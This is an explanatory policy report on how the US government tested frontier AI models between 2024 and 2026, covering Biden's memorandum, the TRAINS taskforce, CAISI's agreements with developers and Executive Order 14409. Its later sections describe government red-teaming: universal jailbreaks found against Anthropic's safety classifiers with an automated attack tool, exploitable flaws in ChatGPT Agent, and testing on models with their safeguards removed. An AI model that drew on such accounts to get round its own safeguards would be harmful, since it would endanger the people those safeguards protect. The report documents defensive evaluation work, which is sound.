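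### The classified annex

Very little is public about the memorandum's classified annex. The public text says the annex covers additional sensitive issues, including "countering adversary use of AI". On the press call, an official said it "primarily addresses adversary threats".

In the memorandum's reporting rules, Biden required the heads of several departments to account for what they had done about their tasks in every section, "including this memorandum's classified annex". The annex therefore seems to have contained orders as well as an assessment of threats. Its stated subject suggests that these orders mostly concerned foreign uses of AI, but the word "primarily" allows for other subjects, and outsiders cannot check whether the orders included further tests of American models. The annex lost its force in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*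 (2026) replaced Biden's memorandum and called for a new classified annex within 90 days.

### Why a civilian office came first

The main arguments for a single civilian contact were convenience and expertise. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) described the institute as staffed by technical experts who understood a quickly changing technology, with streamlined ways of working with the security agencies. Without the institute, a company about to release a model might have to negotiate separately with the NSA, the NNSA and whichever agency was responsible for biological weapons, each with its own lawyers and security rules.

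Unclassified testing is quicker, and it lets testers show the company's engineers exactly which prompts caused problems and compare findings with a foreign government. A company that sells its models worldwide may also prefer its customers to see it working with a standards agency rather than a signals-intelligence agency.

In *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments on the memorandum by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, Caleb Withers argued that classified tests are still needed to understand the full risk from frontier models in the hands of US adversaries. Beyond the need to keep test answers secret, he reasoned that high-quality data on a task can make a model much better at it, and that governments hold much of the data that matters for national security. A hostile state could train a stolen or open-weight model on its own secret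 files. An unclassified test of the original model would reveal little about how capable the retrained one would be, but a US agency could get some idea by training the model on secret American data.

As a civilian intermediary between the secret testers and the company, however, the institute might have to pass on a recommendation without being able to explain the reasons, or even knowing them. Working through an intermediary would also have slowed NNSA's repeated exchanges with Anthropic over the nuclear classifier. The memorandum didn't forbid direct partnerships like this one, which continued. The single contact makes most sense for a developer's first approach to the government and for the large share of testing that needs no secret information.

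### The TRAINS taskforce

The memorandum told agencies to coordinate but did not specify how their testers would do so. On 20 November 2024, less than four weeks later, the US AI Safety Institute announced the TRAINS taskforce, which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presented the taskforce as a way to implement the memorandum.

The founding members came from four departments besides Commerce. The Defense Department's representatives included the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI. Homeland Security's included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. The National Institutes of Health, part of the health department, brought biomedical knowledge.

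The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories into the taskforce. Its version of the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), lists Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The institute could not itself lead tests of AI models for nuclear risks, but the taskforce it chaired included the people best qualified to run them.

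TRAINS covered the nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks in section 3.3 of the memorandum, and added critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". Every government worries that a model could help terrorists build a bomb, and most would gain from sharing what they learn about that risk. But the American army is also interested in whether a model can help an army plan an attack, and it might prefer to keep those findings from allies.

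Members contribute staff, equipment and specialist knowledge. According to NIST's announcement, they develop new tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja described the taskforce as a chance for safety experts to evaluate models before deployment. In May 2026, NIST wrote that evaluators from across government may join CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. An agency can therefore take part in testing a developer's unreleased model without its own relationship with the company.

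TRAINS continued after the institute became CAISI, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST doesn't name the newcomers or explain how it counts agencies, so the growth is hard to measure. The summary beneath the headline of the original announcement listed six bodies (Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and NIH), although the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Neither of NIST's two announcements names the models that members have tested together, so it's unclear how much of TRAINS's work is joint testing and how much is advice.

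### Two groups with the same chair

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco on the same day, with the US institute as chair. Its other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. NIST announced both the Network and TRAINS in its fact sheet on the Network's launch, which listed TRAINS as the fifth item. The institute now led both groups, but only the American agencies in TRAINS could test with classified knowledge.

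The first joint test with foreign partners used publicly available material. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published. The questions came from three public sets covering school-level mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages. The institutes acknowledged that two of the sets were probably saturated, meaning that leading models already scored too well for the results to be informative. The institutes were trying to learn how to test together, not to discover anything new about the model's dangers.

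The British, Singaporean and American teams found that differences in method can change a model's score, which is relevant to secret tests. On the mathematics questions, Singapore first measured 89.9% accuracy, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to how they had extracted the final answers and how much text they had let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On reading comprehension, different instructions to the model led to scores of 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States.

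If three friendly teams can get such different results from one model and one set of public questions, two governments running secret tests could easily disagree, for reasons unrelated to the model, about whether it is dangerous. To find out why, they would have to exchange prompts and transcripts, which classification prevents them from sharing freely. An ally that receives only an American conclusion can't tell whether it would have reached the same one.

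Later joint tests were more ambitious, but the United States was not a listed participant. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a February 2025 exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the testers mostly used adapted public datasets and new tasks from Kenya. One of the two models they tested as agents had closed weights, so the Network had moved beyond models that anyone could download, though it was still mainly interested in testing methods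 rather than in what the models could do.

The United States was still in the Network. NIST says CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss good practice in automated testing. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the group dropped "safety" from its name after that meeting, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

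Britain already had more access than other members of the Network. Time reported that, in the week of the first meeting, the American and British institutes shared preliminary findings from their pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested its biological, cyber and software development capabilities, as well as its safeguards, which both institutes found could be "routinely circumvented". This access came from Anthropic's cooperation with the two institutes, not from Network membership, and the other members had no automatic claim to it.

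Biden's memorandum did little to widen such access. Under Section 3.3, test results go to the President, his national security adviser, other US agencies and the developers, with no provision for allied governments. In a later part, on the government's own use of AI, Biden told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to consider barriers to sharing AI models and "related insights" with allies. He also gave the Pentagon 150 days to study developing AI with selected countries, including how to test the resulting systems at a suitable level of classification. An ally could therefore hope to help test a system it had helped build, but the memorandum gave it no role in the classified testing of a commercial model like Claude.

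### Doubts about money, consent and legal authority

All the testing deadlines fell after 20 January 2025, when Biden left office. Vivek Chilukuri pointed out in the CNAS comments that any such deadline would depend on the next administration. He also thought getting resistant agencies to carry out the memorandum would take years of pressure from the top. Congress hadn't provided money for it, and the memorandum's final section made everything in it "subject to the availability of appropriations".

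The order to test two models in six months was modest for a country with several frontier developers. The memorandum also required yearly assessments of whether the institute's and the Energy Department's testing methods were adequate, which suggests the White House didn't assume they were. TRAINS partly addressed the institute's shortage of capacity by letting it borrow people and computers from larger organisations. But the borrowed staff had other jobs, and the institute couldn't compel their agencies to keep lending them.

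The testing also depended on the companies' consent, because the agreements the institute had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 were voluntary. On the White House press call, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make companies' safety commitments binding. An official replied that work with Congress was continuing and that the memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments. At the San Francisco meeting, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, unequivocally supported mandatory testing but added that governments had to be "really careful" about how they did it.

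The voluntary approach has an advantage, because testers need a company's help to install a model and get the best performance out of it, and a company acting under compulsion might provide only the legal minimum. But the memorandum offered no remedy if the developer that most needs testing declines, or if a company that has agreed changes its mind when a test threatens to delay a release.

The institute's position was insecure too. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), from a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, said that the memorandum formally authorised the institute as developers' main contact. Because that authority came from a president, the next one could withdraw it without Congress's approval. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about the institute's survival, since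 it had grown out of an executive order that Trump intended to repeal. Hersey (2024) wondered in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether the same doubts would hamper international cooperation, and noted that Britain also seemed to be leaning away from compulsory testing.

These fears were only partly right. Trump repealed the executive order, but the institute survived under its new name and kept its role as industry's main contact. He left the memorandum formally in place for more than sixteen months and then replaced all of it, whereas CSIS had suggested he might cancel only particular provisions.

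### Which of the ordered tests took place

The institute probably met its target of two models. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not count, because Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum, and the testing took place before that release. The American and British institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December, well within the deadline. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST doesn't say how many CAISI had finished by April 2025, but CAISI had clearly built the lasting ability to test models before release that the memorandum ordered.

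NNSA's continuing work on Claude is good evidence that the Energy Department could do what Biden had asked. It doesn't show whether NNSA ever completed an evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, or whether it tested fine-tuned versions as well as the original.

Much less is public about the NSA's share of the work. The agency could take part in the institute's tests as a member of TRAINS, but there is no public account of it running a classified cyber test of a named model by its February 2025 deadline. It may have run several, since the memorandum didn't require it to announce them.

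The chemical and biological work is similarly obscure. The roadmap was meant for the national security adviser, and the pilot project's results had no stated recipient. The first reports to the President were due in July 2025, six months into the new administration. Biden hadn't ordered anyone to publish them, so outsiders can't tell what they contained or whether the agencies wrote them.

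## The Commerce Department's testing agreements with developers, 2024 to May 2026

In his memorandum, Biden told the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models before release, but the institute depended on companies to provide them. It already had separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had announced on 29 August 2024, eight weeks before Biden signed the memorandum. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks.

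Both agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). A company that withheld a model, or delivered it the night before launch, might break a promise without breaking the law. NIST announced the agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders don't know what counts as a major new model, how early the institute should get one, or whether "access" means an online connection or a copy of the weights.

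Britain was involved from the start. The American institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on suggesting safety improvements to the two companies. The two institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before the end of the year, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the o1 tests.

### A new name and a new list of tasks

The institute changed significantly at the start of Trump's second term, and observers expected it to shift its focus from AI safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship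 and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

Despite this language, Lutnick kept much of the institute's testing role. CAISI would stay inside NIST and remain the industry's primary point of contact in government. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He didn't mention AI systems acting on their own, privacy or discrimination, which Biden's memorandum had included.

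The new list of duties dealt much more with foreign competitors. CAISI had to assess what adversaries' AI systems could do, whether they contained hidden backdoors, and how the United States compared with its rivals. It also had to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This made its relationship with a country like Britain awkward, since it might test a model alongside British officials and later oppose rules they wanted to write in response to the results.

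The Trump White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025, with a section on putting the US government at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan called for CAISI to do this in partnership with the developers, and for NIST and other agencies to prioritize hiring leading AI researchers. Justin Curl's list of the plan's tasks gives the subjects as cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, a wider range than Lutnick's examples. In March 2026, CAISI's own national security tests still covered only cyber, chemistry and biology, according to a presentation that NIST (2026) gave to its advisory committee. NNSA had kept the nuclear work.

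The plan also called for CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, write evaluation guidelines for other agencies and help set security standards for data centres. CAISI had little money for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The plan also gave CAISI no power to demand a model, so its testing still depended on its agreements with the companies.

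### What the testers found in 2025

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. These accounts are the most detailed public evidence of what the companies gained from the agreements.

CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year, in cyber, chemical, biological and other subjects, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In July 2025 it also began testing the security of a finished product, ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and software on a customer's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version.

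The testers found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but after further work it developed an attack that got past those protections about half the time, and an attacker who fails once can often try again. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

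The agreements allow testing both before and after release, and the ChatGPT Agent case suggests that testing after release is useful. CAISI had seen the agent early, but OpenAI's account implies that CAISI found the flaws while testing the public version. Finding them took expertise in both AI and ordinary computer security, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it took secret knowledge. A foreign agency with equally good staff and the same access could probably have found them too.

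Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two institutes tested the company's constitutional classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to get harmful material out of Claude. The institutes tested several versions, including some that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before Anthropic released those models, and continued testing afterwards. They found several ways to get harmful requests or answers past the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests.

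Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and improved its detection of others. It restructured its safeguards in response to one jailbreak, because patching that single attack would have left similar ones open. The testers found another jailbreak with an automated system they built to improve their attacks step by step, and Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its filters when it published its account. Anthropic credits most of the discoveries to "government red-teamers" without separating the two institutes, so outsiders cannot tell which were American. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) similarly describes the research behind both companies' improvements as a partnership with UK AISI.

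The companies chose what to publish, and they have more reason to describe flaws they have repaired than flaws they haven't. Anthropic doesn't say how many weaknesses the testers found or how often their attacks worked before and after the repairs. Both accounts deal mainly with safeguards and product security. Neither gives CAISI's results on what the models could contribute to a cyber attack or a chemical weapon, which is what national security agencies most want to know.

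### How testers use a model without its safeguards

Anthropic gave the government testers versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. The reduced-safeguard versions serve two purposes.

One reason to test a model without its refusals is to measure what it is capable of. In an invented example, the public version of a model answers 10 of 100 dangerous questions correctly and refuses the rest, while the same model without its refusals answers 70 correctly. An ordinary user could get the 10 answers on a first attempt, but all 70 would be available if the safeguards failed or if a thief copied the weights and removed the safeguards. A government that saw only the public version could badly underestimate the danger.

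The other purpose is to test the safeguards. Anthropic said testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. They could also score harmful answers more precisely. A jailbroken model sometimes complies but gives a confused answer, and comparing that answer with the unprotected model's shows how much useful information the jailbreak extracted.

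Removing safeguards makes the testers' job easier than a criminal's, so their success rate doesn't measure the risk to the public. OpenAI made this point about its work with UK AISI, whose testers could see internal information and didn't have to worry about being banned. Some of the failures they found would have been much harder for a malicious user to discover. The tests are still useful because they help a developer learn about a weakness before a malicious user does.

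Testers also need permission, because companies' terms of service generally forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. OpenAI expects its monitoring to flag people who try this, and expects them to be banned eventually. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST listed a waiver of these terms among the benefits of CAISI's memoranda, so that CAISI could "jailbreak and probe for security issues". A foreign government without an agreement can buy an ordinary account, but risks losing the account once it starts testing seriously.

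### What CAISI told NIST's advisers

NIST gave the presentation on 27 March 2026, and CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, was one of the speakers. The slides are the closest thing to a published summary of the memoranda's terms. Besides the waiver, they list "privileged access" to models before and after deployment and the confidential sharing of evaluation results. Developers use the results to improve their safeguards, and CAISI uses them to develop better tests.

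The slides are less clear about who had signed. They list the partners as "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA". GSA is the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. If CAISI had three memoranda with frontier developers, a third developer had signed before any public announcement, since only OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements were public in March. If three was the total, that is too few to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI and GSA. The "3" may instead refer to three kinds of partner.

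The entry shows that CAISI had a formal agreement with UK AISI but reveals little about its contents. The slide lists the same benefits for every memorandum, and several make no sense for UK AISI, which has no frontier models to share and no terms of service to waive. Confidential exchange of results fits best. The presentation does not indicate whether CAISI had to share a particular result with the British, or whether a developer could object.

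CAISI used other kinds of agreement to get test material and data. Its partners included the non-profit AI evaluator METR, the data company Scale AI, the research organisation RAND, SecureBio and several universities. More than 290 organisations had joined through a single consortium agreement. Some partners gave CAISI access to private benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that their owners keep unpublished so developers can't train models on them. These questions are confidential but not classified, and their owners could also offer them to a foreign government.

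NIST described CAISI as a "central hub" within the US government for testing AI models. One aim of its TRAINS taskforce was to pass findings to important partners in the national security community "for use in their mission space". The slides don't explain this phrase or describe any particular use, but for the NSA, an intelligence agency, it could cover much more than advising a company on its safeguards. The slides do make it clear that developers aren't the only ones who benefit from the tests.

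### The agreements of 5 May 2026

CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The day before, news organisations had reported that the White House was considering an executive order on testing models before release. Chris Fall had recently become CAISI's director. His predecessor, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, according to Axios.

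Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release and do related research with the companies. It can use models with reduced safeguards when developers supply them, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. NIST wrote that they leave enough flexibility to respond quickly as AI advances.

Some news reports made these terms sound firmer than they were. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that testing would take place in classified environments, but NIST hadn't said that any test had happened in one or that every model would be tested in one. Reuters reported that the companies would hand over new models before deploying them. NIST wrote only that the agreements "enable" evaluations before deployment, which doesn't rule out a company deciding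 case by case whether to hand over a model.

Support for classified testing was still an important change, at least in what the government said publicly. Lutnick's statement had given CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations, and in January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) still described CAISI's work on national security risks as unclassified. The simplest explanation that also fits the new agreements is that CAISI arranges the access and another agency, such as the NSA, leads the classified part. The NSA or a weapons laboratory could then use secret questions to test a model that a civilian office had obtained.

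Early industry reactions were favourable. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right body to do this work and that giving it a strong role could help international cooperation on safety and security.

The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website six days after publishing it. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the link first produced an error message and later redirected to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. It didn't show that anyone had cancelled the agreements, and NIST had already sent out the text of the announcement in an e-mail bulletin.

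### What changed for OpenAI and Anthropic

According to the same announcement, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Nextgov/FCW took these to be deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", and MeriTalk also took the renegotiated agreements to be those from August 2024. Since the new versions reflect the Action Plan, the parties probably finished them after July 2025.

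Nobody has published either version, so their clauses can't be compared. In its 2024 announcement, NIST mentioned safety research and close collaboration with the British institute. In its 2026 announcement, it mentioned international competition, reduced safeguards and classified environments, but not Britain. However, an announcement may leave out terms that an agreement contains. Anthropic was already giving CAISI unprotected models by September 2025, for instance, although NIST hadn't mentioned such models when it announced the original agreement.

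There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. A company would be foolish to share its unprotected models and known weaknesses with a tester who might publish them before it could fix the problems. But NIST could disclose the basic terms without helping anyone attack a model, including how much notice a developer must give, whether it may refuse a test, and who receives the results. For a foreign government, the most useful clause would be any that limits what CAISI or the developer may share abroad. The public record doesn't show whether such a clause exists.

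### More than 40 evaluations

CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, or about two a month over the 20 months since the first agreements. That is much faster than the two models in six months that Biden ordered tested, and it shows that the agreements were in regular use.

NIST doesn't define an evaluation, though, so it's unclear how many models CAISI has tested. If CAISI counts cyber, chemical and biological tests of one model as three evaluations, 40 evaluations would cover about 13 models, or fewer if it also counts repeat tests separately. The total appears to include assessments after release, and perhaps other research, as well as pre-deployment tests, but NIST doesn't break it down.

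NIST also doesn't say how many evaluations used reduced-safeguard models, how many involved classified questions, or how long the testers had. It would be even more useful to know how many major models the companies released without a CAISI test. Forty evaluations would be impressive if they covered nearly every important release, but less so if developers had kept back the models that worried them most. The count doesn't show whether any result delayed a launch. In June 2026, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, which would leave outsiders with even less information.

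### How privileged the access was

The access that NIST calls "privileged" is more than an ordinary customer gets, but the 2025 record doesn't show that it is more than the British government gets. In September 2025, the companies described the following access.

| Kind of access | CAISI | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's safeguards before release | Several early versions | Several early versions |
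| Anthropic's models without safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's internal documents and live filter scores | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's systems before release | Early access to ChatGPT Agent | Unreleased prototypes of its safeguards |
| OpenAI's models with safeguards removed | Not mentioned | Yes |
| OpenAI's internal policies and the reasoning of its safety monitors | Not mentioned | Yes |

Anthropic describes the same access for both institutes. OpenAI describes deeper access for Britain's AI Security Institute, which began testing its protections against biological misuse in May 2025. The British institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

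The evidence shows that a foreign government could get reduced-safeguard models and unreleased systems, which might seem reserved for the United States. It doesn't prove that OpenAI gave Britain more than it gave the US government. OpenAI was describing two different projects, and a team testing biological safeguards has more use for a reduced-safeguard model than a team looking for security flaws in a product. CAISI may have had the same models for its separate chemical and biological evaluations, which OpenAI mentions only briefly.

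Neither company says on which day each institute received a model, so these accounts don't show whether CAISI got access a week or two before UK AISI. The British case also can't be generalized to other allies, because UK AISI had years of experience, a much larger budget than CAISI and its own relationships with the companies. The published joint exercises of the wider International Network don't show that its other members had comparable access.

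The clearest American advantage over Britain was what the government could do with a model once it had one. CAISI could bring in evaluators from the NSA and the Energy Department, and by May 2026 its agreements supported tests in classified environments. Britain has its own secret knowledge, but neither company's account mentions a classified British test. CAISI could also send its findings to American security agencies, while Britain would receive only those that the US government or the developer chose to share.

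No published term of the agreements gave the US government a say over who else could test a model. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that frontier AI development should happen in close collaboration with "allied governments". On the day CAISI announced its agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft also announced one with UK AISI in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

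## Executive Order 14409 and the NSA's classified benchmark, April to July 2026

When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, the White House was already considering stronger measures, largely because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April but held back a general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It let a limited group of companies and organisations use the model to look for security flaws, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts.

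Policymakers in Washington worried that hacking no longer required many skilled hackers. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) said advanced models could find unknown flaws, write working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) and run complex attacks with very little human input. The outside evidence on Mythos was more mixed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Faster exploitation is still a serious problem for a government with old networks, because attackers can use published flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

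It is less clear who in government had the model. Gizmodo's description of the recipients doesn't mention any agency. CAISI had the most obvious route to it, since Anthropic had agreed to provide major new models before release. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model in June, days before export controls took the model offline. But that was a later model, so the test doesn't show that CAISI or the NSA had the preview in April.

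In late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity, met technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos Preview and similar models. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the office was also discussing a rule that would make the Pentagon test any model used by federal, state or local government. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported a day later that the leading companies were cooperating, partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

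Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR attributes this to reported objections from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June.

### The clauses on frontier models

Much of Executive Order 14409 is about defending American computer networks. Its third section, on frontier models, required the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a testing process and a framework for early access within 60 days, by 1 August. The agencies had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Secretary, who would act through the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI, which had been testing models from the same companies since 2024.

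The three agencies had to develop and maintain a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Public benchmarks give some idea of what the classified process might include. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two that British and American testers used on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model can progress from triggering a flaw to running arbitrary code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the most capable American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.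 Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models completed it in six and seven.

The agencies also had to decide what result would make a model a covered frontier model, and that threshold is classified. Even the number of attempts a model gets can affect whether it is covered. Suppose the rule covered any model that completes The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and so escape coverage by chance. Outsiders could spot this problem in a public rule and ask for more attempts, but they can't tell whether a classified rule has it.

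The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. As the order stands, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the framework. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wanted the designation to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a model's ability to speed up AI research (in Rosen and O'Brien's collection, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*).

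**The NSA director's decision.** The order describes the threshold and then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. The phrase could mean deciding where the threshold lies or deciding whether a particular model crosses it. Rosen and O'Brien read it the second way. If they are right, the Treasury and CISA have an equal part in setting the threshold; otherwise, the director could set it as well as apply it. In either case, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. The Commerce and Energy Departments are not on this shorter list.

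Designation doesn't oblige a developer to do anything. It only makes the model eligible for the voluntary arrangements that follow.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. Because the criteria are secret, the developer may have no other way to find out, but asking also tells the NSA that the model exists. IAPS researcher Joe O'Brien wanted the NSA to consider models that companies intend to use only internally, which may be their most capable. The order's wording would let a developer submit such a model, but the period of government access depends on a planned release, which an internal model doesn't have.

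The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and how it uses the model. The order doesn't specify whether access means an online connection or a copy of the weights, or whether the developer should remove the model's safeguards. Officials had to settle those questions in the framework, which they finished in August but didn't publish.

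Bearman expected the government to use its early access to a model for defence as well as testing, for example by searching its own systems for flaws. If so, American agencies could begin repairs a month before the chosen partners, while a foreign government running the same software might not know the flaws existed.

The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. No such procedure existed when Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The order doesn't require partners to be American, and it doesn't mention allied governments. An ally could therefore become a trusted partner, but it has no right to be one and would probably need the support of both the developer and the US government.

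Under the final clause, the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or government clearance before a company develops or releases a model. But the order separately preserves agencies' existing legal authority, which includes export controls. The Commerce Department used that authority later in June to bar foreign users from two Anthropic models.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that a voluntary scheme can become an expected standard once most companies join, because those that stay out may face informal pressure. The companies' reasons for cooperating in May suggest that this pressure predated the scheme. Transformer describes the administration as "delaying then approving" OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which sounds rather like clearance, regardless of its legal basis.

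### When the 30 days run

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to other trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. Many news reports got this timing wrong. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described a period of up to 30 days before models "are released", and the summary of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* has companies sharing previews before release to the public.

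For example, the developer of an imaginary model called Heron might ask the government on 1 September 2026 whether the model is covered. The NSA director decides on 11 September that it is, and the developer gives the government access on 14 September. Thirty days later, on 14 October, the developer releases Heron to banks, hospitals and software companies that it chose with the government. The public gets the model on 25 November.

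The government gets Heron 30 days before the partners and 72 days before the public. A foreign government that isn't a partner waits the full 72 days. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, American officials would first see the model on 26 October, 12 days after the partners, which would defeat the purpose of giving the government the first look.

The mistake makes no difference if a developer releases a model to everyone at once instead of to partners first. The order doesn't cover that case, though it would be sensible to count back from the public release. The order's wording suits a staged release, like the one Anthropic had used for Mythos.

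The main change from the May draft was the length of the period. BGR reports that the draft allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Assuming the same release dates, the three limits would apply to Heron as follows.

| Longest period of government access before partners | Earliest access to Heron | Lead over the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, as some in industry wanted | 30 September | 56 days |
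| 30 days, in the signed order | 14 September | 72 days |
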